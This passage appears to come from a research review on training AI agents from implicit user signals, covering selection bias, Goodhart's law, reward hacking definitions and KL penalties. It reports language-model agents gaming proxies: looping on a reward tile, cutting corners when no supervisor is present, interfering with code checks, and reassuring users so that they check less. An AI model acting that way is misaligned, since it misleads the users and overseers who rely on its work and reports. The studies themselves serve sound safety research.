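Most users give no explicit verdict, and those who do are rarely typical. Suppose users of the agent that succeeds on 70% of runs click thumbs-down after 10% of failures and thumbs-up after 2% of successes. A thousand runs then produce 30 thumbs-down and 14 thumbs-up, so only 32% of the ratings are positive. This is selection bias, where the chance that a case enters the data depends on what is being measured. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%.

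The ratings alone are not enough to determine the size of the bias, because they provide only two counts and there are three unknowns: the agent's success rate, the share of successes that users rate, and the share of failures that they rate. The same 14 and 30 clicks could come from an agent that succeeds half the time, with users rating 2.8% of successes and 6% of failures, or from one that succeeds 90% of the time, with users rating 1.6% of successes and 30% of failures.

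A missing rating is just as hard to interpret. In the example, 956 of the 1,000 runs receive no rating, and 72% of those are successes. Han and colleagues label every response without a heart as 0, the same as a bad one. If users marked a fixed share of good responses, these labels would still rank responses correctly on average. But Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the chatbot. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore give a correct answer about tax a low score because of its subject.

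Asking for ratings gets feedback from more users, but not from all of them. Chai requests a star rating on 5% of its chatbots' responses, but Irvine and colleagues calculate the score only from the users who answer.

### Late signals and long runs

How long developers wait for an event also affects what it means. Suppose that when users of the 70% agent re-run a task, they do so within an hour if it failed and a week later if it succeeded. With a one-day window, the re-run rate is 18%, and every re-run follows a failure. With an eight-day window, the rate is 39%, and fewer than half of the re-runs follow a failure. A short window is better here, but it would miss a failure that a manager discovers only at the end of the quarter, such as a region left out of the report.

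Long windows also make new versions hard to compare with old ones. If developers released a version yesterday, its users have had no time to order next week's report, so its re-run rate is 18% against the old version's 39%, even if the two are identical. Developers can avoid this by counting re-runs over the same number of days for both versions. This assumes that users of both take equally long to come back.

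Waiting longer has practical drawbacks. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length over twelve hours, but they had to follow users for thirty days to measure retention, and each user had to keep the same chatbot throughout. Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to model than hearts, because it comes so long after any particular response and may have little to do with it.

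Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of the agent's actions to reward or punish once the signal arrives. If the agent took twenty steps to write the report and left out a region in the third, a −1 for the whole run also counts against the nineteen sound steps. Over many varied runs this error tends to average out, because sound steps also appear in successful runs. A return is harder to attribute because it reflects many more actions. Suppose a user receives 100 responses in a month, and together good responses raise the chance of a return by ten percentage points. Each response contributes a tenth of a point on average, and detecting an effect 100 times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many users.

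*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that take several steps and receive one signal at the end, with language-model agents as one motivation. It assumes that the hidden reward depends on the context, the final state and the last action, and that the user reacts to the result rather than to how the agent reached it. The second assumption is doubtful for users who watch the agent work or wait for it, since *Worth the Wait?* found that even the way an answer appears on screen can change users' votes.

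They also identify final states in which the learner can't learn anything from feedback, because every available action has the same expected reward. Their example is a conversation in which the agent can only say that it doesn't know. The designers have to specify the value of such a state, or the learner can't tell whether to avoid it.

In a simulated three-step task, with the meaning of the feedback reversed in 30% of episodes, the agent reached an average reward of about 0.70, where the best possible was 0.729. On two-turn restaurant and cinema bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1. Longer tasks are harder to learn from. Under the theoretical guarantee, which applies only if all the assumptions hold, halving the average loss per episode takes about 16 times as many episodes, compared with about 8 times in the single-step version.

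### Corrections and what they assume

Developers can remove some of these distortions by assigning users to agent versions at random. The two groups then have similar users and tasks on average, so a difference in re-runs comes from the agents. This assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's behaviour, which may be false when colleagues share reports. Random assignment also doesn't show what the re-runs mean. A large trial of the agents in the table would precisely measure re-run rates of 52% for the better agent and 20% for the worse one, and developers who penalized re-runs would still pick the worse agent.

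Interaction-grounded learning randomises the actions instead, so the learner can observe how feedback changes with the action. For a language model, developers could show each user one of several drafts at random. But the theory requires random actions to fail, and a good model's drafts mostly succeed. Adding deliberately bad drafts would meet that condition, but would give some users worse answers.

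Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for records having unequal chances of appearing in the data. It weights each record by 1 divided by its probability of appearing. In the thumbs example, each thumbs-up stands for 1/0.02 = 50 successes and each thumbs-down for 1/0.10 = 10 failures. The 14 thumbs-up therefore represent 700 successes and the 30 thumbs-down represent 300 failures, which recovers the true success rate of 70%. Developers can use the same method to evaluate a new policy from old logs. If the old policy chose a long report 10% of the time and the new one always does, each long report in the log counts ten times.

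The method needs accurate, nonzero probabilities. Developers can record how often the agent chose each action, but they can't calculate from the clicks alone how often satisfied users stay silent. Small probabilities also produce large weights, so a few unusual records can dominate the result.

Morandi and Viswanathan use a related correction called post-stratification. They sort conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and weight each topic by its share of all traffic rather than its share of ratings. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are coding and half are travel planning. Coding tasks succeed 90% of the time and 1% of their users leave a rating, while travel tasks succeed 50% of the time and 9% of their users leave one. The raw ratings would be 54% positive, but weighting the two topics equally gives the correct 70%. The basic method assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied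 users within a topic are equally likely to leave a rating.

Their full model drops that assumption but needs outside information about how readily each group reacts. In simulations with sparse feedback, its estimates were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while versions without that information were off by 22 to 33. They say operators can get what they need from the feedback channel without knowing which responses were good. That seems optimistic, since the counts of 14 and 30 are consistent with success rates of 50%, 70% and 90%.

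Developers can get the missing information by asking a random sample of users whether the task succeeded and, if they re-ran it, why. The sample has to include users who didn't re-run, because the two agents look almost equally good among those who did. In the table, 77% of the better agent's re-runs follow a success, compared with 75% of the worse agent's. Among users who didn't re-run, the success rates are 83% and 44%. Averaging each agent's two rates, weighted by the number of users in each group, gives the true success rates of 80% and 50%. Developers have to repeat the survey for each new version of the agent, because training can change users' habits as well as the agent's success rate.

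A language model could guess the reasons more easily, but it may miss the ones that matter most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when given the user's feedback. In cases that a model could not fix without that feedback, the model acting as judge often failed to detect the improvement.

Surveys still have selection bias if satisfied users ignore the question more often than dissatisfied ones. They also depend on users knowing whether the agent succeeded, and a manager who hasn't noticed the missing region will report a success.

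## Theory: what happens when a proxy is optimised

Suppose developers have surveyed their users, corrected for who answers, and found a signal that tracks success well for the current agent. When they train on that signal, the agent starts to produce outputs that were rare when they checked the signal, and it favours the ones that the signal overrates.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that patterns in data tend to break down once people use them to control the system. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

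### Four ways a proxy can fail

Proxies fail for different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. If a team tries twenty report formats and keeps the one that users edit least, that format is probably good, but chance probably also reduced the number of edits, for example because its users were in a hurry that week.

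In the extremal variant, training pushes the agent into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among chats of five to twenty messages, the longer ones may be more satisfying. But a chatbot rewarded for length may produce chats that run to 200 messages because it never gets to the point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

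In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy trained with that reward model will then write longer answers that are no better.

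In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A coding agent rewarded for each reuse of its scripts could similarly inflate its reward by splitting one script into five that call one another.

### Noise that only dilutes the gain

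The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let Q be the quality of an output and E an error unrelated to quality, such as the user's mood. The developers observe only the score S = Q + E. Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances σQ² and σE². An output with score *s* then has an expected quality of

*s* × σQ² / (σQ² + σE²).

The fraction of any apparent gain that is real equals the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. The covariance is σQ² because the error is independent of quality.

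If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality (σQ = 1, σE = 2), the share is one fifth. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 responses and shows the one with the highest score. That response has an average score of 5.6 and an average quality of 1.1. With 10,000 drafts, the averages rise to 8.6 and 1.7. The chosen response's score is higher than its quality on average, but choosing from more drafts still improves quality.

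Developers can allow for this by discounting the scores. They can also average the reactions of several users. With four users per output and independent errors, the error variance falls from 4 to 1, and the real share rises from one fifth to one half. Errors that users have in common, such as those caused by how an answer appears on screen, don't average out.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because the relationship between score and quality in this example is the same at every level, so nothing collapses.

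### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the score equals quality, except that one output in 1,000 receives 10 extra points regardless of its quality. For example, a dashboard might reload itself and log a return visit each time. The developers again choose the draft with the highest score.

| Number of drafts | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
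| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 drafts more than doubles the score but lowers quality by about 40%. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty, and a faulty draft is nearly always the one selected.

Over-optimisation happens when optimising a policy further against a proxy lowers its true quality. Gao and colleagues documented this in language models in 2022. They used one reward model as the proxy and another, the "gold" model, in place of true quality. As they optimised the policy further against the proxy, the scores it received from the gold model eventually fell.

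Every error in the table has the same size, so a much larger search would start to pick the best of the faulty drafts. The search would not recover in this way if the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. An extremely high score would then probably be due to one huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies whose error is independent of quality. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that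 selection can even be harmful, because the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's.

For user signals, this matters most when developers reward counts. A re-run either happens or doesn't, so the error in one record is limited. Counts of visits and reuses have no such limit, and a single automated job can produce thousands. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but warn that a cap can itself distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses. An agent can also still game a yes-or-no signal by producing a "yes" without completing the task successfully.

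Heavy tails may not be the usual cause of over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues found came from errors that depend on quality. For example, users might judge very good and very bad reports accurately but mediocre ones erratically. The highest scores can then all go to mediocre reports that users happened to overrate, even if scores are right on average at every level of quality.

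### Two definitions of reward hacking

A developer would ideally want a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

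Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms that earns more reward never lowers the true value. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less.

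These results depend on the robot making a definite choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

A proxy has to reflect how far apart outputs are in value, as well as their order. Suppose users always keep an excellent report, keep an adequate one half the time, and never keep a wrong one, and that the true values of these reports are 1, 0.9 and 0. The keep rate then ranks the three correctly. But an agent that writes excellent reports 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time has a keep rate of 0.6 and an average value of 0.6, while an agent that always writes adequate reports has a keep rate of 0.5 and an average value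 of 0.9. Optimising the keep rate therefore favours the first agent, even though its reports are worth less on average.

The penalty on re-runs discussed earlier meets this standard as long as the shares of successes and failures that users re-run stay fixed.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a proxy can count as hackable even though training may never reach the harmful policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a looser definition based on how designers choose proxies in practice. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation *r* over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as the current agent. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

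They illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. With ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The correlation had held because ordinary drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. In the same way, a link between re-runs and failure in last year's logs is evidence about last year's agent, and it may not hold for an agent trained to reduce re-runs.

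### Changing the users instead of the work

User signals add another difficulty because the agent can change the people who produce them. Manheim and Garrabrant give a physical analogy in which someone builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind, and the windmills alter the wind.

An agent can change what users notice. Suppose the earlier agent, with a 70% success rate and a 39% re-run rate, presents its work so confidently that users re-run only 30% of failures instead of 60%. Its re-run rate then falls to 30%. To get the same reduction through better work, it would have to succeed every time.

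Optimising a proxy can also change which users stay. Suppose half the users check every report and re-run 40% of their tasks, while the other half barely look at the reports and re-run 10%. The average re-run rate is 25%. If the agent irritates the careful users until they leave, the average drops to 10%, although no report has improved.

Finally, optimising the proxy can change what users want. A chatbot rewarded for return visits earns more reward if people come to want its company every day, even if they didn't at first. This case is harder to judge because the users may sincerely approve of their new habit. Developers then have to decide whether to define the intended outcome by what users wanted before they used the chatbot or by what they want now.

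Everitt and colleagues studied a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. For example, Skalse and colleagues describe an agent interfering with a sensor or with the computer memory that stores the reward. When the reward comes from user behaviour, the user's judgement is part of that process. Some researchers distinguish tampering from gaming a reward without interfering with its source, but Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise. A closing note that assures the manager her figures are final could count as either, since it is an ordinary part of the report and also affects how carefully she checks it.

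The incentive to influence users depends partly on how long after a response developers keep counting rewards. If a response earns reward only from the user's next message, training does not directly reward the agent for making someone dependent over several months. But reassuring the user earns reward immediately, and policies trained on simulated users have learned to manipulate them. Developers can also reintroduce the long-term incentive by using monthly retention to choose between versions of the agent.

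### Do language-model agents exploit proxies?

Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could actively manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could. In more recent experiments, language-model agents have readily exploited proxies, at least when the reward comes from a game or an automated test.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid games designed for safety research. Some of the games have an observed reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut costs points only while a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to always avoid it.

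Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom of the scale, and the gap between the observed and hidden rewards appeared only later. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one.

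Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes that failed. They gave credit for individual steps, prompted the models to explore, showed them ten past steps instead of two, and added a bonus for varied output. The exploration prompt only delayed the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models were competent enough to find the nearest reward at once, so the models never tried the better strategy and training could not reinforce it.

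Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the Boat Race result would probably not count as reward hacking, because the models' hidden reward started so low that ending near 0 was no worse. But stepping on and off a tile is gaming the proxy. A comparison with the old policy can therefore miss gaming when the old policy was poor.

Larger models showed similar gaps without any training on the games. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 on the observed reward in Absent Supervisor and 13.4 on the hidden one. These results are weaker evidence because the prompts did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, more than half the distance to the maximum. Much of its earlier failure probably occurred because it did not know the task.

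The pattern also appears in programming. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models by rewarding them when their code passed an automated check that the code could interfere with. When the prompt described ways to interfere, the pass rate rose during training, but a stricter check found almost no working programs. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

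An agent can also follow a bad signal within a single conversation. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding models false feedback that a correct program had failed a test. Even recent models sometimes abandoned the correct program and wrote one that satisfied the false test. Adding such feedback to the training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A user who complains about a correct report could mislead an agent in the same way.

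### Is a good proxy safe if the policy changes only a little?

Many developers would reply that they never optimise a proxy without limit. They start with a good policy and penalise it for moving too far. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability over outputs:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)].

Here π₀ is the old policy, π is the new one, and the sum runs over all outputs x. Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(U(x)/β), where U(x) is its proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the old one.

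The reply is correct when the errors are independent and normal. In the example with σQ = 1 and σE = 2, a policy with a divergence of 2 gains 4.5 on the proxy and 0.9 in quality. Allowing four times the divergence doubles both gains.

A policy can exploit rare, large errors in the proxy despite a penalty on divergence from the old policy. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives one output a score of 1,000, and the old policy produces that output once in a million times. A new policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average with a divergence of only 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with a divergence close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the old one.

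They also looked for such outputs in practice by searching for text that Starling 7B would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the Llama chatbot that using it 1% of the time would create a divergence of more than 13 while raising reward by about 0.02. A KL penalty would easily prevent that exploit. But they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so worse exploits may exist.

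Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for another measure, the χ² divergence. It is the average, over everything the new policy does, of how many times as often it does that thing as the old policy, minus 1. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the old policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.9 and the proxy improves by 0.5. With a χ² divergence of 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.31. With a divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not improve. The result also requires that the new policy only does things the old one had some chance of doing.

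The divergence between the new policy and the old one has to cover the situations they reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the old policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several environments, including a chatbot whose "true" reward came from a large reward model and whose proxy reward came from a smaller one.

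| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, apart from a slight loss with the KL penalty in insulin dosing. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was within the variation across training runs. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent when a chatbot's training covers only one response at a time, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because they show each penalty at the strength that produced the highest true reward, and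 developers who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

For the same reason, they can't easily calculate *r*. They can estimate it with a survey, but the estimate applies to the policy in use at the time. They also can't rely on a reward model's accuracy on standard tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this accuracy may not predict how well the reward model works in training, and that many reward models become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

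Stopping early has a similar limitation, because developers need some measure of the intended outcome to know when to stop. At Meta, the policy trained hardest on hearts was the one that learned to say goodbye, so weaker optimisation would probably have been safer. But developers may get little warning. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

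A penalty on the policy also doesn't limit how much users change. Suppose the old agent ended one report in twenty with an assurance that it had checked the figures, and the new agent ends every report that way. The divergence is log 20, or about 3, for the whole report, which is roughly the same as from choosing the best of 50 drafts. The penalty is therefore about the same for both changes, even if one gives the manager a better report and the other only makes her less likely to look for the missing region.

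## Log studies and trials: do users' actions track success?

To test whether a downstream signal tracks success, researchers need an independent measure of success. They have asked searchers to rate their results, timed programmers with and without AI, and asked people who took a chatbot's advice whether they would apologise after a quarrel. The earliest studies concern web search, because search engines recorded repeated queries and return visits long before language-model agents existed.

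### The bug that improved Bing's figures

Microsoft tests changes to its search engine, Bing, with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Microsoft's executives judged Bing by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a great success by their measures.

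The users searched more because the first results hadn't answered their questions. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more relevant compared with the search results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

The case is strong evidence that worse output can raise a signal, because the assignment was random and the bug leaves little doubt about which version was worse. But it is one incident that Kohavi and colleagues chose because it was surprising, so it doesn't show how often extra queries mean worse results.

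To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries in a month into

users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session,

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session should fall when results improve, but they also fall when people give up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key measure, because satisfied users should come back more often.

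Separating sessions per user from queries per session matters because total queries can rise when results get worse. Suppose users make 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, and worse results change this to 9.7 visits with 2.3 queries each. Queries per user rise by about 12%, although people are visiting less. Kohavi and colleagues argue for sessions per user as a metric, but they don't compare it with what users thought of their results. Sessions per user can also rise after a failed search, since someone who gives up and tries again after lunch adds a session.

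Revenue can also rise for good reasons. In a later book with the same main title, Kohavi describes a new layout for Bing's ad titles that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. The increase set off an automatic alert, because one that large usually comes from a bug, but the result held up when the team repeated the test. Nobody could have told this change apart from the broken search results by looking at revenue alone.

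The number of recorded user actions can change even when users' behavior does not. In another Bing test, added code made the browser pause slightly after each click on a search result, and the number of recorded clicks went up. Websites lose some clicks because the browser moves to the next page before it has finished reporting them, and a longer pause reduces these losses. So the extra clicks probably reflect better recording, not more interest in the results. An agent's developers could likewise mistake a change in logging for a change in user behavior if they changed the agent and the program that logs re-runs at the same time.

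### Struggling and exploring

People also make many queries when a search is going well, for instance when they are learning about a new subject. For *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) sampled 3,000 long sessions from Bing's logs, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Crowd workers read the queries and looked at the pages the user had opened. They labelled 36% of the sessions as struggling, meaning that the user had trouble finding the required information, 40% as exploring, and 23% as exploring with some struggle.

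Exploring and struggling sessions had similar numbers of different queries, averaging 4.50 and 4.36, and the gap could easily be chance. But the judges considered more than three quarters of the exploring sessions successful, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones. Successful exploring sessions alone made up about 30% of long sessions, and a rule that treated every long session as a failure would have mislabelled them all.

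How the queries changed was more informative. Struggling users stayed closer to the wording of their first query than exploring users did. Exploring users also clicked on more results later in the session and generally spent longer on the pages they opened. A model trained on these and other features identified the type of session correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring". Using only the first query's text and past users' behaviour after the same query gave 74% accuracy, partly because people tend to explore when they search for travel or clothes and to struggle when they search for software.

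Hassan and colleagues then tested whether the type of session helped to predict success. A model that used only the sequence of queries and clicks was right about 71% of the time. Adding the predicted type raised this to 74%, and adding the judges' label raised it to 77%. So knowing why people kept searching improved the predictions, but even with the judges' label, the model misclassified almost a quarter of sessions.

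These figures depend on judges who were not the searchers. The judges saw much of the same evidence as the model, so some of the model's accuracy may come from learning what looks like a struggle to an outsider. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking searchers during the search.

An earlier study by Fox and colleagues used a browser that recorded searchers' activity and asked them to rate their satisfaction. Clicks, time spent on a page and the way a session ended together predicted satisfaction well. Users who left a page quickly, or who clicked on four or more results for one query, tended to be dissatisfied. Later work by Hassan added rewording a query after a click as a sign of dissatisfaction. In these studies, users' behaviour tracked their satisfaction, at least when the researchers combined several signals.

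None of those signals is safe to use alone. A long time on a page often means the user has found something useful, and struggling users spent longest on the pages from their last query, where many of them finally found the answer. But Hassan and colleagues also cite research in which people spent longer on pages when the task was harder, so a reward for reading time could favour confusing pages.

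Users can also succeed without being satisfied. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015), in *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, point out that struggling is frustrating even if the user eventually finds the answer. A developer who rewards only final success would give an agent that needs five corrections the same score as one that gets the task right immediately.

Some successes are hard to see in search logs. A user who reads a phone number on the results page and leaves without clicking has succeeded, but the log looks the same as if the user had given up. Search researchers call this kind of success "good abandonment."

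The search studies also leave out most of the repetition that matters for recurring tasks. People often repeat a search to get back to a page they already know. Hassan and colleagues removed the 250 most frequent queries of this kind, such as "facebook", and merged duplicate queries. Kohavi and colleagues use a measure that counts identical queries from the same user within half an hour as one. These choices make sense for studying difficult searches, but they remove the closest equivalent of a manager who orders the same report every Monday. The finding that struggling users stay close to their first query supports treating a quick, slightly reworded request as a bad sign, but not an identical request a week later.

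### Accepted code and faster programmers

For coding assistants, the nearest equivalent of a click on a search result is an accepted suggestion. Several trials have found that suggestions save time. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub's Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. This shows that having Copilot helped with that task, but not whether programmers who accepted more suggestions gained more, or whether a model with a higher acceptance rate would have helped them more.

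The task was also easy for an AI tool. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) note that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. Studies of real work have found that AI increases output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes. But these measures are proxies too, since AI can write longer code and programmers can split the same work into more submissions.

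*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) directly compared programmers' acceptance of suggestions with the time they needed to complete tasks. The 243 participants, most of them computer-science students, spent 35 minutes solving short programming tasks in a web editor. They worked alone or with one of seven models, which either suggested code in the editor or answered questions in a chat window. The models had no information about the task unless the participant described it, so they had to infer what the participant wanted, as in ordinary use.

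The main comparison involves GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 7 billion | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
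| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

The smaller Code Llama saved participants no time. They finished sooner with the larger one, but they accepted its suggestions less often, copied slightly less from its chat and rated it as less helpful. A developer choosing between the two by acceptance would therefore have picked the smaller one. Many participants complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers took about ten seconds instead of five, although the delay had no significant effect on performance.

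Only 25 to 35 people used most of the models, so chance could explain some of these differences, including the gap in acceptance between the two Code Llamas and the larger one's advantage over working alone. The clearest result is that participants were 23% faster with the larger chat model than with the smaller one, with a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) from 3% to 39%. Their copying rates were nevertheless similar, at 27% and 29%. GPT-3.5 came first on both acceptance and time saved. The study is therefore better evidence that preferences can miss a real improvement than that they rank models backwards.

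Acceptance matched how helpful participants said the models were. It seems to measure how the help felt, which is a reasonable goal but different from finishing sooner. It also depends on timing, since participants were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion when they had asked for one. A model can therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing suggestions only on request, without writing better code.

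Programmers often accept a suggestion to see it properly formatted and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger Code Llama stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller Code Llama, and those two models also saved participants more time. On these short tasks, acceptance alone was a weak signal, and checking whether the suggestion was still there up to a minute later gave a better one.

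A developer would still have to choose whether to measure survival per accepted suggestion or per suggestion shown. The survival rate covers only accepted suggestions, and participants accepted about 5 in 100 from the larger Code Llama and 9 in 100 from the smaller one. Even if all 5 from the larger model survived, the smaller model would have more surviving suggestions per 100 shown if participants deleted fewer than four of its 9. A reward for each surviving suggestion could therefore favour the less useful model. Survival for a minute in a practice editor also doesn't show whether code will last for months in a real project, where *Will It Survive?* found that the file containing the code matters more.

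### Developers who felt faster

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

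The researchers measured how long each task took, including time spent revising the code after another developer had reviewed it. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make the AI look productive by splitting up the work. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they mistakenly believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could judge their work in general but misjudged what AI contributed. Economists and machine-learning researchers did no better, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

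Some of the developers' recorded behaviour would have encouraged an AI company without revealing the slowdown. They accepted nearly 44% of the AI's output, which would give an average reward of almost 0.19 per suggestion under Cursor's illustrative scheme for Tab. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's expected length. Many also kept using Cursor.

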